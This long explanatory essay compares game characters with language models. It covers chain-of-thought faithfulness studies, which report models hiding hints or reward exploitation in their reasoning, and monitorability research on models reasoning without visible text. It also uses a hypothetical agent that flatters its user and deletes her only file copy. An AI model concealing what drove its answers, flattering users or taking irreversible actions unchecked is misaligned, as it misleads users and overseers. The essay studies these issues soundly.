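Developers can reduce the problem by reversing the order, so that the game chooses an action and checks that it is possible before the model puts it into words. The guard's promises would then be reliable as long as the model stuck to the action it was given, though he could promise much less. His false memories need a different fix. Developers could leave the cook with the sack as an error, or the game could store him as a fact and create him if the player goes looking, much as Watch Dogs: Legion gives a passerby a past once the player takes an interest in him.

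### A town run by sentences

In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park, Morris and colleagues connected words and actions more closely. They built Smallville, a small simulated town resembling The Sims, and used an early version of ChatGPT to run its 25 inhabitants. At each step, the model writes a sentence about what a character is doing, such as "Isabella Rodriguez is writing in her journal." The program turns the sentence into movements, and a language model turns it into emojis that appear above her head. Anyone who clicks on her can read the full sentence.

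The design makes this sentence a nearly faithful signal of what Isabella does. A guard's bark describes a state that his program has already entered, but Isabella's program makes no decision separate from the sentence. If the model had written that she was checking her email, she would have done that instead.

A promise about tomorrow is harder to keep, because the character has to remember it. Smallville's program stores each character's experiences as a list of sentences. The list soon gets too long for the model to read, so the program gives each memory a score and passes on only the highest-scoring ones that fit:

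score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency falls by 0.5 percent for every hour of game time since the program last retrieved the memory, so it takes almost six days to halve. Importance is the model's own rating of the event from 1 to 10, such as 2 for cleaning a room and 8 for asking someone on a date. Relevance measures how similar the memory's meaning is to the current situation. The program rescales all three scores to run from 0 to 1 before adding them.

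Suppose that Maria, another inhabitant, is deciding what to do on the evening of February 14, and that she has only three memories (the scores are invented):

| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isabella invited her to a party this evening | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| She is studying for a chemistry test | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| The refrigerator is empty | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

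The invitation ranks highest even though it is the oldest memory. Among hundreds of memories, it might not rank high enough to be selected, and then Maria would stay at home after accepting it. She could also remember the party and still plan something else.

In their simulation, Park and colleagues gave one character, Isabella, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party and gave another, Maria, a crush on a student named Klaus. Isabella invited people she met and decorated the café, and Maria helped her and asked Klaus to come. Nobody had scripted these invitations, and five characters turned up at the right time.

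From time to time, the program also prompts the model to draw general conclusions from a character's recent memories, and stores them as new memories. Park and colleagues call these reflections. Without reflections, Klaus said he would most like to spend an hour with Wolfgang, a neighbor he often passed but hardly knew, but with them he chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

Park and colleagues interviewed the characters with and without access to memory, reflection and planning. All three made the answers substantially more believable. The most common errors in their tests were failing to retrieve the right memory, embellishing a memory with invented details, and speaking too formally. Only the last is likely to make a character less convincing to someone who hasn't read its memories, and an invented detail can make an answer more believable while making it less accurate.

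The model they used is now several generations old. Current models write much better dialogue, but better dialogue doesn't let a character do something the game has no action for.

### Questioning a suspect

A murder mystery is a good setting for characters like these, because suspects mostly have to talk. In Dead Meat, by the British studio Meaning Machine, the player interrogates a suspect in a husband's killing and can ask anything, by voice or keyboard. CoSTAR Foresight Lab's *Meaning Machine* explains that early versions used language models on remote servers, which cost money, caused delays and needed a constant internet connection. According to Game Industry Library's *Meaning Machine*, the studio is moving to smaller models that can run on the player's own computer. It also uses a "director system" of hundreds of notes to keep the story consistent and well paced, so the suspects don't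 make everything up.

Meaning Machine also advertises *Game Conscious™ Dialogue*, in which characters discuss what happened in battles in the strategy game Dota 2 and who won. This product requires even less from the game, because the model needs facts from it but doesn't have to make anything happen. Anyone could check the model's remarks against a record of the match.

The university lab and the studio jointly held playtests of Dead Meat in spring 2025, according to Bristol Digital Game Lab's *Recap* (2025). The University of Bristol (2026) summarizes the first half of the results, from 68 sessions with two of the studio's games. The researchers used established questionnaires, interviews, game logs and recordings of players thinking aloud. Enjoyment was 95 percent, 97 percent found the game rewarding, and 75 percent felt it let them express themselves or make meaningful choices. University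 of Bristol's *What Good Are AI NPCs?* describes seven strategies players used on the suspects, including playing good cop and bad cop.

Meaning Machine sells games and technology built on such characters, so it had an interest in good results. Wccftech's *Study Conducted by a Studio Making a Game With AI-Powered NPCs* points this out but adds that the funding was public. Two of the four people who presented the study at the Game Developers Conference came from the studio. GDC's *What Good Are AI NPCs?* (2026) lists the session as presented by NVIDIA, which sells the chips that run many language models. These interests don't mean the figures are wrong. University researchers took part, and players may well have enjoyed themselves.

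These figures are fairly limited evidence, though. According to PC Gamer's *Company that makes generative AI-powered NPCs reports that 95% of players enjoy*, each participant played for only 20 minutes, which is short enough for novelty to sustain their enjoyment. Players also seem to have known beforehand that a language model wrote the dialogue. People who dislike the idea may have stayed away, and the rest may have been more absorbed because they knew, like the students whom Denisova and Cairns falsely told that a game had adaptive AI. The reported results also include no comparison with a version of the same mystery in which a human wrote the dialogue.

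More importantly for a detective game, we can't judge from players' enjoyment whether the suspects' statements were consistent. Suppose a suspect says that she was in the garden at nine and later says that she was in the bath. In a written mystery this would be a lie, but if a language model generated her lines, it may be the model's mistake, and the player can't tell which. The player might enjoy the discovery and rate the game just as highly either way, then accuse the wrong person.

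### Planting a hint

Meaning Machine can check a suspect's alibi against the studio's notes, but researchers have no comparable record for checking a language model's explanation of how it reached an answer. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) calls this text faithful to the extent that its steps correspond to the processes that produced the answer. Those processes are hard to interpret directly, so researchers usually look for inconsistencies in what the model does.

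In the best-known test, a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, and the model answers B. The researcher then asks the question again with a hint, such as "I think it's C, but I'd like to hear your view." If the model now answers C, the hint probably changed its answer, and the researcher checks whether the written reasoning mentions it. The reasoning counts as unfaithful if it argues for C using only the facts of the question.

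faithfulness rate = changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all changed answers

If a hint changes 40 answers out of 100 and the model acknowledges the hint in 10 of those 40, the rate is 25 percent. The 60 unchanged answers don't count, because there is no sign that the hint affected them.

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the most influential version of this test in 2025. Richard Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it only 25 percent of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. The unfaithful explanations were longer on average than the faithful ones, so the models weren't leaving out the hint to save space. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates only modestly before they leveled off. When training led models to exploit hints to earn rewards,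 they mentioned this in their reasoning less than 2 percent of the time.

Both of those models are old now, and results from two models are weak evidence about the rest. Young gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 models whose weights are public, including DeepSeek-R1. The other 11 were newer or trained differently. The hints included a user's suggested answer, a visual pattern and information in the question's metadata. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each kind of hint, for a total of 41,832 answers. The hints changed 10,276 answers, or about 29 percent of those given with a hint.

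The rate at which a model's reasoning acknowledged the hints it was given ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Across all the models, the rate was 53.9 percent when the hint was a user's suggestion and 35.5 percent when it appealed to consistency.

Young also ran a keyword search and found that the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognize the hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that a final answer is usually a short case for the chosen option and leaves out much of the reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint, even when the model acknowledged it in its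 reasoning.

These percentages depend heavily on what the judge counts as acknowledging a hint. If the reasoning includes "the user thinks it's C" but then argues for C on other grounds, one judge may count that as acknowledgment and another may not. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases with three methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For users' suggestions, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. So it is reasonable to compare models within Young's study, but not to treat the difference between one of its figures and Anthropic's 25 percent as a measure of how much models have improved.

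A single model's rate of acknowledging hints can also vary widely with the kind of hint. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, working on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. This may be because a harmful hint gives the model something to argue against, while a helpful one just makes the puzzle easier.

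Artificial hints may exaggerate the problem, since people don't usually slip answers into their questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* therefore looks for unfaithfulness without them, for instance by asking pairs of questions that can't both be answered yes. A researcher might ask whether one river is longer than another, and separately whether the second is longer than the first. If the model says yes both times and gives a plausible geographical argument for each, at least one argument can't be the real reason for the answer. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

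### Could the reasoning be deleted?

When a language model chooses answer C because the user suggested it and then argues for C, the argument matches the answer but didn't cause it. Similarly, the soldiers in F.E.A.R. shout orders that match their squad's movements but don't cause them.

But deleting a model's reasoning can change its answer, because a language model writes its text a small piece at a time and works out each piece from everything before it, including what it has just written. Suppose a model multiplies 46 by 43:

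46 × 40 = 1,840
46 × 3 = 138
1,840 + 138 = 1,978

A researcher can stop the model after the first line, change 1,840 to 1,940 and let it continue. If it ends with 2,078, the answer depended on the written number. If it still ends with 1,978, the model either corrected the error or reached the answer another way. Young describes an earlier study in which Lanham and colleagues used this approach on Claude models. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, and found that its effect on the answer varied greatly from task to task.

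*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why the effect should be greatest on tasks that take many steps. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed number of layers to produce each piece of text. This limits how many steps, each depending on the one before, a model can do in one pass. If a task needs more, the model has to write some of the information it uses into the text so that it can read it in the next pass.

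A person may still be unable to find a model's reasoning in its chain of thought, because the model could in principle use ordinary words with private meanings. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* considers this unlikely, because models first learn from ordinary language and keep a strong tendency to use words in their usual way.

The same argument applies to the hint tests. Picking C because somebody suggested C takes so few steps that the model can do it without writing anything down. Multiple-choice questions with planted answers are therefore among the least likely places to find faithful reasoning. They show that a model's text can omit an important cause of its answer, but they don't show that the model makes no use of its text when it works through a long proof. The same chain of thought can contain calculations the model needs and a wrong explanation of why it gave its answer.

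Among game characters, the closest comparison to written reasoning at its best is Isabella's sentence about her journal, which people could read and which also determined what she did next. A guard's bark would be comparable only if he shouted "He's behind the crates!" and his program used those words to set where he searched.

### When models can do more without writing

The argument from long tasks depends on how much a model can do before it needs to write out its reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., OpenAI, November 2026) studies two properties that should affect how much people can learn from a model's reasoning. One is how well the model solves problems without writing any reasoning. The other is controllability, or how well it can shape its reasoning on request, for example by avoiding a certain word.

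A model's ability to solve a problem without writing out the steps matters because any steps it still writes could be like the soldiers' shouts. Controllability matters because if a model can easily change how its reasoning reads, we learn less from the text about what it needed to write to get the answer.

Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity before their later training were better at reasoning without writing out their steps. Some changes to the models' architecture also improved this ability. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Companies try to lower perplexity because doing so generally makes models more capable, so ordinary progress also makes the models' written reasoning less informative.

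A newer study found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase models' control over their reasoning. Earlier, OpenAI had found that models had surprisingly little of this control, and that it fell quickly with more training after the first stage and with more time to think. The two results don't necessarily contradict each other, since "more training" can mean many things and the newer study shows only that these methods *can* increase control. But the earlier result is no longer a strong reason to expect that further training will keep reasoning informative.

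Wang and colleagues call both properties imperfect stand-ins for what they want to know. A model that can answer without reasoning may still reason honestly when it has the chance, just as a person who can do a sum in her head may still write it out. Even so, they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers thought OpenAI's Astra model did less of its reasoning in visible text. In a forum post, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) mentions reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times before writing anything. If so, Astra can take more steps in sequence for each piece of text, so it can do longer tasks without writing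 out any of the work.

The post also collects evidence that perplexity and unwritten reasoning are strongly linked. It calls for every leading company to publish, as OpenAI has, how its models' perplexity relates to the length of the tasks they can complete without writing out their reasoning.

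## When does intentional language about AI systems help, and when does it mislead?

People who work with a language model can rarely inspect how it reached a decision, so they tend to explain its behavior in the words they would use for a colleague. For example, a user might ask an agent, a language model that can run commands on her computer and read the results, to summarize the spending figures in budget.csv. The file isn't in the folder, so the agent searches elsewhere, finds an older version, and writes a summary that calls her spending plan excellent. She then tells it to delete the old versions to save space, and it does, although one of them was the only copy left. Afterward she might say that it knew the file was missing, that it wants to please her, and that it was afraid to say no.

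As with game characters, intentional language about AI systems is useful when it helps us predict something new, holds in unplanned situations, and names a state that drives the behavior. But nobody has a short table of rules for a language model, so we have to use a rough account of its training where we would use a game character's code.

### "It knows the file is missing"

The user can predict a good deal from this sentence, even if she has never seen the agent do any of it before. The agent shouldn't try to open budget.csv again unless something changes. It should look elsewhere or ask her. If she puts the file back and the agent checks again, it should use the file.

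Without the word "knows," the explanation is roughly that when the agent listed the folder, the computer's reply became part of the text the model uses to generate what comes next. Training has made commands that fit such a reply much more likely than commands that don't. This is accurate, but she can't tell from it which commands fit. To work that out, she would have to ask what somebody who knew the file was missing would do.

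The sentence would be false if the agent reported figures from the missing file, or if it said the file was missing and then ran a command that needed it. A researcher could test the sentence more strictly by changing the computer's reply to list budget.csv and then letting the agent continue. If the agent still searched the other folders, it would be following a routine that did not depend on the reply.

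The researcher should check what the agent does as well as what it says. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, models represent what someone believes separately from what is true, and these representations can affect their answers to questions about beliefs. But models don't reliably use them when planning. An agent might correctly answer that a coworker still thinks the file is in the folder, but never plan to tell him it's gone.

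Saying that an agent "knows" something can also mislead the user about its memory. A colleague who found the file missing on Monday would remember on Tuesday, but the agent won't if Tuesday's session starts from a blank text and its developers haven't given it anywhere to keep notes. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers (2025) distinguishes active beliefs, which a neural network would encode in its current activity, from standing beliefs, which it would encode in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The model's information about the capital of France is in its weights, so it is available in every session, unlike the information about the missing file.

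Some philosophers would object to the user saying "knows" at all. Murray Shanahan argued in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that a bare language model doesn't literally know or believe anything, because it can't check its words against an external reality. He allowed that a larger system built around a model might meet this standard if it was more than a simple conversational agent. An agent that can list a folder, and that changes its plan when it finds a file, can check its words in at least one way. By Shanahan's standard, it has a better claim to know that the file is missing than a chatbot without tools has to know anything about Paris.

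Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who defend the view that language models have full cognitive lives, think this standard is much too strict. They start from the observation that models answer questions and make suggestions, and they take these descriptions literally. They argue that answering questions suggests knowledge, and that knowledge involves belief. They refuse to start from low-level facts, such as that a model predicts text, because describing people in terms of neurons would make them look mindless too. That seems right, but they move too quickly from answering to knowing, since a search page also returns correct answers. The case that the agent knows something is stronger because the same piece of information affects its answers, its searches and its next command.

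Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) take the opposite position in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that a sentence has a literal meaning only if the right kinds of intentions lie behind it, and that language models can't plausibly have them. Even if they are right, the user can still learn from the agent's output that the file is missing, just as people can learn a tree's age from its rings, which have no literal meaning either.

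### "It wants to please you"

If the agent is trying to please the user, it will praise her work more than a stranger's and give way when she disputes a correct answer. It should also adapt to what she likes, giving her harsh criticism if that pleases her.

Sycophancy, in which an assistant agrees with or flatters users, can be described in terms of training. Companies turn a model that continues text into an assistant by training it further on judgments about which of its answers are better. If the people judging tend to prefer answers that agree with them or flatter them, training makes such answers more likely. The result could be a general tendency to produce whatever the current user will like, or a narrower habit, such as praising anything users say they wrote. The two would look the same in most conversations.

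A researcher could tell them apart by asking a model to grade the same 50 spending plans out of ten with different introductions. These are invented averages:

| What the user says | If the model wants to please | If it has a habit of praising users' work |
|---|---|---|
| "A stranger wrote this" | 6 | 6 |
| "I wrote this" | 8 | 8 |
| "I wrote this, and I'd be happiest if you were hard on it" | 5 | 8 |

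If the model gave about 6 every time, neither description would fit. An 8 in the last row would show that "it wants to please you" is false, at least for grading, even though that description had predicted the first two rows. Similarly, the apes in Far Cry seemed afraid of water until a player got one to leap in.

Some philosophers hold that to want something is just to pass such tests. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) discusses this view, called interpretationism, which judges claims about beliefs and desires by how well they explain behavior, much as Dennett does. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have used it to ask what ChatGPT wants. An interpretationist would use the table to compare explanations of the model's behavior. The claim that the model only wants to produce likely text would compare badly, because no one could use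 it to predict the grade.

DeVita objects in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretationism attributes mental states to too many artificial systems. Chalmers tries to avoid this dispute by speaking of "quasi-desires." A system has a quasi-desire if people can interpret its behavior as if it had the desire, whether or not it has a mind. But Congdon (2025) points out in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that even Eliza could then have a quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. Congdon feels that the difference between Eliza and a language model is not just a matter of degree.

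Eliza is a less serious problem for interpretationism than it seems, because a desire to know more doesn't explain its behavior well. Frankish (2024) notes in *What are large language models doing* that people ask questions because they want to know something and think the listener may be able to tell them. Someone who wanted to know more about your father would stop asking once you had explained, or ask something that followed from the explanation. Eliza picked its next question by ranking keywords. A model that gave the grades in the middle column would have adjusted to a preference it had only just read about, which Eliza could not do.

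Cappelen and Dever make the related point that the impression of talking to someone fades quickly with Eliza but lasts with language models. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) reply in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that better performance might only strengthen the illusion. They are right that a lasting impression proves little, and predictions that could have failed during the conversation but turned out to be correct are better evidence.

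### Who wants to please you?

Even if the sentence passes the test, it isn't obvious what "it" refers to. In *Role play with large language models*, a 2023 article in Nature, Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggested thinking of a chatbot as playing a part. The conversation sets up a character, usually a helpful assistant, and the model continues the text as that character would.

Their best example is the guessing game Twenty Questions. A chatbot says it has thought of an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it. If the user gives up, asks what the object was, and regenerates the reply several times, she may get a different object each time, all consistent with the earlier answers. So the character had an object in mind, but the model had not selected one. The pedestrians who get a destination only when a player follows them work much the same way.

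If the assistant is a character the model plays, "it wants to please you" may be true of the assistant in the way that "he hates his uncle" is true of Hamlet. When a user tells the model to play a gruff editor instead, the flattery should stop. If the editor criticizes her spelling harshly but still calls her plan excellent, the tendency to flatter belongs to the model more than to the character. In either case, the agent's actions have real effects, such as deleting her files.

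In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers suggests instead that we talk to a "quasi-agent," a virtual entity tied to one thread of conversation, and not to the abstract model or the hardware. This view fits the missing file well, because only the user's thread contains the computer's reply. It fits the flattery less well. If training produced the flattery, it will probably appear in every thread, including those of people who have never mentioned a budget.

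### Looking for goals inside the model

A model's behavior may not show whether it is trying to please the user. A model can expect an answer to please the user without aiming for that, just as an honest critic can predict what an author would like to hear. Chalmers therefore wants researchers to look for beliefs and goals in a model's internal workings, an approach he calls propositional interpretability.

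He argues that it isn't enough to find which concepts are active. If a model is representing "kill" and "humans," the thought could be "kill humans" or "don't kill humans." Knowing the whole thought isn't enough either, because a model could believe that something has happened, want it to happen, or merely be supposing it for the sake of argument. His long-term aim is a "thought log" that records a system's most relevant attitudes over time. For the user's agent, part of it might read:

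| Attitude | Content |
|---|---|
| Belief | budget.csv is not in this folder |
| 70 percent confidence | There is a copy in the archive |
| Goal | The user gets a summary |
| Belief | She will like hearing that her plan is excellent |

The last line is a belief, so it supports only the claim that the agent can predict her reaction. It would support the claim that the agent wants to please her if it were a goal.

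Chalmers thinks we can keep such a log without settling whether the system has a mind. A thermostat plausibly represents that the room is at 60 degrees and has the goal of bringing it to 70, and he is willing to count both as attitudes in a generalized sense.

*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* objects that a method of this kind faces "ecological worries" even in standard cases, because an internal pattern might play the role of a belief in a researcher's test but not in ordinary use. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask both whether models have the right internal representations and whether they are disposed to act on them. Asking both questions about the flattering agent would mean finding a pattern that looks like the goal of pleasing the user, suppressing it, and checking whether the praise stops in ordinary conversations.

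### "It was afraid to say no"

Predictions also follow from the user's last sentence. If fear kept the agent from objecting, it should object more often when it has less to fear. Telling it beforehand "You can refuse, and nobody will mind" should make it more likely to warn her about the last copy. It should also become more obedient as she gets angrier.

If a company's judges gave low marks to needless refusals, training made the model much more likely to carry out an ordinary request than to object to it. It may also be that nothing the model had read identified the file as the only copy. The agent might later say that it was afraid to push back, but it has learned from many texts in which people explain themselves this way, and models' accounts of their own decisions often leave out what influenced them.

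The claim that the agent was afraid would be false if it hadn't registered that this was the last copy, or if it complied just as often whether the user was calm, furious or inviting it to refuse. If its behavior did change as a frightened person's would, it might have a state that works somewhat like fear. A comment on Language Log's *Annals of Anthropomorphism* (2026) quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 as describing "activation of internal features for negative emotions," such as panic. If researchers suppressed such a feature and the agent began to object more, "afraid" would describe a cause of its compliance.

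But most people who say that someone was afraid also mean that the fear felt bad, and none of these tests could show that. Freire and colleagues separate agency (including planning and self-control) from experience (including pain and consciousness), and point out that a system can have agency without experience. Many users don't separate them. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2024 study by Colombatto and Fleming in which a majority of a representative US sample attributed some degree of experience to ChatGPT. Frequent users attributed more, though this doesn't show whether using it changed their views or people with such views use it more.

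Asking a model about its feelings doesn't help much in determining whether it has any. In preliminary tests of older OpenAI models, Karami, Lutz and colleagues (*Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, 2026) found that direct questions about inner states often produced disclaimers such as "I don't have feelings or relationships the way humans do." They therefore also wrote indirect and role-playing prompts that might get around the disclaimers. If the wording of a question can determine whether a model denies having feelings, its denials are no stronger as evidence than its claims to have them.

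*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) claims to rule out consciousness in today's language models. It argues that known methods could turn a language model into a system that gives the same outputs but that nobody should count as conscious, much like Block's machine, which replies from stored conversations. Any theory that counts the model as conscious because of its outputs would then have to count the substitute as conscious too, while a theory that ignores outputs would be hard to test. According to the paper, humans escape this problem because they never stop learning. Its conclusion therefore depends on models staying fixed after training, and may not cover a future model that kept learning as it worked.

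In a passage quoted on Language Log, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang compares believing that language models are conscious to believing that consciousnesses lie dormant in every Word document containing a chat transcript. The comparison is a good argument against the transcript being conscious, but a less convincing one against the model being conscious, because a document doesn't compute what comes next. Saying that an agent "knows the file is missing" still helps us predict its next command, whether or not the agent feels anything.

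### How much of the mind is in the interface?

Critics of anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human qualities to nonhuman things, have good explanations for why people go beyond the evidence. Freire and colleagues propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind in language that merely resembles what minds produce, much as people see faces in clouds. They add that this doesn't make every attribution wrong. The comparison is also limited, because a face in a cloud doesn't help anyone predict what the cloud will do next, whereas saying of an AI system that "it knows the file is missing" lets people predict its behavior and check the prediction.

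Interface design, like language, affects how people understand an AI system. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (Cheng and Murthy, 2026) describes how chatbots borrow the look of messaging apps, with turns, text that appears as if someone were speaking, and blinking dots that make computation look like thinking. It contrasts this with a language model inside a boombox that creates music to suit someone's dancing, which people treat as a tool. These are design examples, and the paper didn't test them in an experiment. Another example, a talking parrot that sits on the user's shoulder to suggest mere imitation, could also mislead people. A user who thought her agent was only imitating speech wouldn't expect it to search an archive.

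Adrian de Wynter, a researcher at Microsoft and the University of York, has taken this line of criticism furthest, using the strategy game Age of Empires II. The game has an editor that lets players build their own maps. In *A Perceptron in Age of Empires II*, de Wynter describes using the editor to make logic circuits out of goats, where a goat on grass stands for 0 and a goat on a bridge stands for 1.

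De Wynter combined these circuits into a perceptron, one of the simplest kinds of neural network, with two inputs that each have a weight. Two circuits each compare one input with its weight and output 1 if they match. A third outputs 1 only if both pairs match. The network should learn to output 1 only when both inputs are 1, so both weights have to become 1. If the second weight were 0, the network would wrongly output 1 for the inputs 1 and 0. Another circuit compares each output with the correct one and calculates new weights. De Wynter has tested its logic outside the game but, according to his page, is still scripting the version with goats.

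Nobody would mistake the goat neural network in Age of Empires II for a person, and it is nowhere near a language model. But *If LLMs Have Human-Like Attributes, Then So Does Age of Empires II* (de Wynter, 2026) proves that the game is Turing-complete, so an idealized version with no limits on size or time could run any computation, including a language model's. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft researcher builds a working neural network out of goats*, de Wynter imagines the 667,000 people of Greater Boston carrying out a language model's computation by texting one another the steps. Their answers would match the chatbot's, but hardly anyone would conclude from them that Boston was afraid.

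De Wynter is right that much of the impression comes from packaging, but the same predictions work without it. Suppose goats ran the user's agent. Somebody enters the computer's reply that budget.csv isn't in the folder, and after a very long time the goats' positions spell out a command to search the archive. If the reply had listed the file, they would have spelled out a command to open it. "It knows the file is missing" predicts the goats' output as well as it predicted the chatbot's. In his abstract, de Wynter accepts that responses to prompts could stay the same, so his argument doesn't rule out using talk of knowledge and goals to predict those responses.

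His argument challenges talk of feeling more strongly, because the goats remove the quick, fluent replies that made fear seem plausible. But it can't show that the fear was never there. If an interface can make people see feelings that don't exist, a city full of people sending texts might also make them overlook real ones. A commenter on Language Log argues that a program that is conscious in a data center would still be conscious on a slower system.

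De Wynter also argues that researchers who assume models have a trait and then find it are reasoning in a circle, and that if they don't find it, they can't tell whether the assumption or the experiment was at fault. The Decoder reports that he examined 315 papers from mid-2024 to mid-2026 and classed 57 percent as assuming human-like traits. Of the 47 that made such traits their subject, 77 percent concluded that models have them.

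Those figures depend on what counts as an assumption. De Wynter holds that even researchers who set out to disprove that a model can explain itself assume there is a self to explain. But a person can ask whether someone plays the guitar without assuming that they do. Likewise, the test with the altered folder listing doesn't require assuming that the agent knows anything, and it specifies in advance which results would count against the claim that it does. De Wynter's complaint does apply to studies in which every result would have counted as support.

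De Wynter recommends reporting only what can be observed, in the form "under this condition, the model produces this output." That rule is sensible for claims about morality or self-awareness, which rarely come with a clear test. But in the missing file example, it would replace one short sentence with a long list of conditions and outputs that still wouldn't cover new situations.

### Where the comparison with games breaks down

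Language models differ from game characters in ways that make some intentional language safer and some riskier. First, their competence is real. Squadmates in Ghost Recon Wildlands only appeared to shoot well, but a proof is correct no matter what produced it. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. This supports describing such a model in terms of knowledge and goals, because asking what would help solve the problem is a good way to predict its next step.

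Broad performance doesn't justify describing an AI system as having feelings. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) warns against treating such performance as evidence of agency or experience, and equally against concluding that models understand nothing because of the way they predict text. Competence in one area can also make users overconfident about a system's abilities in another. Someone who has read about an AI system proving a theorem may assume that an agent would notice it was about to delete the last copy of a file.

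Second, nobody wrote the agent's lines. Far Cry's mercenary would say he hates bugs even if the island had none. What the agent says about the folder can depend on the folder's contents, so it can be evidence of what the agent has registered. Its statements about feelings are weaker evidence, because the model learned to write from people who had feelings and described them, and it can produce a convincing account of fear whether or not it has any. Companies also influence the wording. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has said that it trained Claude to use phrases such as "I believe."

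Language models also act in settings that nobody designed for them. A level designer can keep players away from the water where the mercenaries' behavior stops making sense, but the makers of an agent don't know what is on each user's computer. Each new folder therefore tests people's descriptions of the agent's knowledge and goals, and a description that keeps working there deserves more trust than one that works only in a demonstration. Failures also do more harm than in a game, since the user lost her budget and a player who misreads a guard loses a few minutes.

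Finally, players know they are playing, and many want the illusion. People who ask a chatbot about an illness or a contract haven't agreed to an illusion, so they can't treat the chatbot's apparent concern as part of a story. Some users do choose fiction, for example by asking a model to play a character. But So and colleagues point out that some people have come to treat chatbots as romantic partners, and The Decoder lists reinforced delusions among the dangers de Wynter sees. This is a reason to be stricter about words for feelings than game designers need to be.

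A user who refuses to say that an agent "knows" or "wants" something may predict its behavior less well. But if she uses these words, she should be ready to say what would prove her wrong. Suppose she thinks the agent deleted her last copy of a file out of fear. She may try being gentler next time, but if the agent never registered that there was only one copy, being gentle won't protect the next file.

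## How can an AI agent be designed so that people read it correctly?

The user who lost her budget had told the agent to delete the old versions. Before it did, she needed to see that one of them was the only copy left. Robot designers face a similar problem, because someone working beside a robot arm has to know where it is going before it gets there. Roboticists have described mathematically how people infer this.

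### Guessing a goal from part of a movement

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes legible motion from predictable motion. Motion is legible if an observer who has seen only the start of it can quickly and confidently infer the right goal. It is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect.

The first guess follows Bayes' rule, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

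P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is how likely the observer thought the goal was before the robot moved. The term before it is how likely the robot would be to start this way if it had that goal. To estimate that, the model assumes that people expect robots to be efficient, so a path becomes exponentially less likely as its length, or another measure of inefficiency, increases. If length is the measure, the estimate for each goal depends on the detour, or how much longer the whole trip becomes because the robot started this way.

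Suppose a robot's hand is 40 centimeters in front of a shelf, midway between a red cup on the left and a green cup on the right. The cups are 20 centimeters apart, so each is 41.2 centimeters from the hand. The robot's target is the green cup, and the hand can go straight there or swing out to the right first. The table compares the two reaches after the hand has moved 10 centimeters toward the shelf. The observer at first considers both cups equally likely, and every 2 centimeters of detour adds one unit of penalty, a figure invented for this example.

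| | Straight reach | Reach that swings right |
|---|---|---|
| Traveled so far | 10.3 cm | 12.8 cm |
| Detour if the goal is green | 0 cm | 1.6 cm |
| Detour if the goal is red | 1.6 cm | 6.6 cm |
| Probability of green | 69% | 92% |

For the straight reach, green gets a weight of exp(0) = 1 and red gets exp(−0.8) = 0.45, so the probability of green is 1 / 1.45, or 69 percent. The swing is slightly inefficient for reaching the green cup but very inefficient for reaching the red one, so it rules out red sooner. It is also less predictable, because an observer who knew the robot was reaching for the green cup would consider the swing only about 45 percent as likely as the straight reach.

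The observer's starting assumption matters too. Suppose she asked for the red cup and is 80 percent sure the robot will reach for it, but the robot misheard and is going for the green one. At the same point in the movement, the straight reach leaves her thinking green is only 36 percent likely. The swing raises that to 75 percent, which gives her a better chance of stopping the robot in time.

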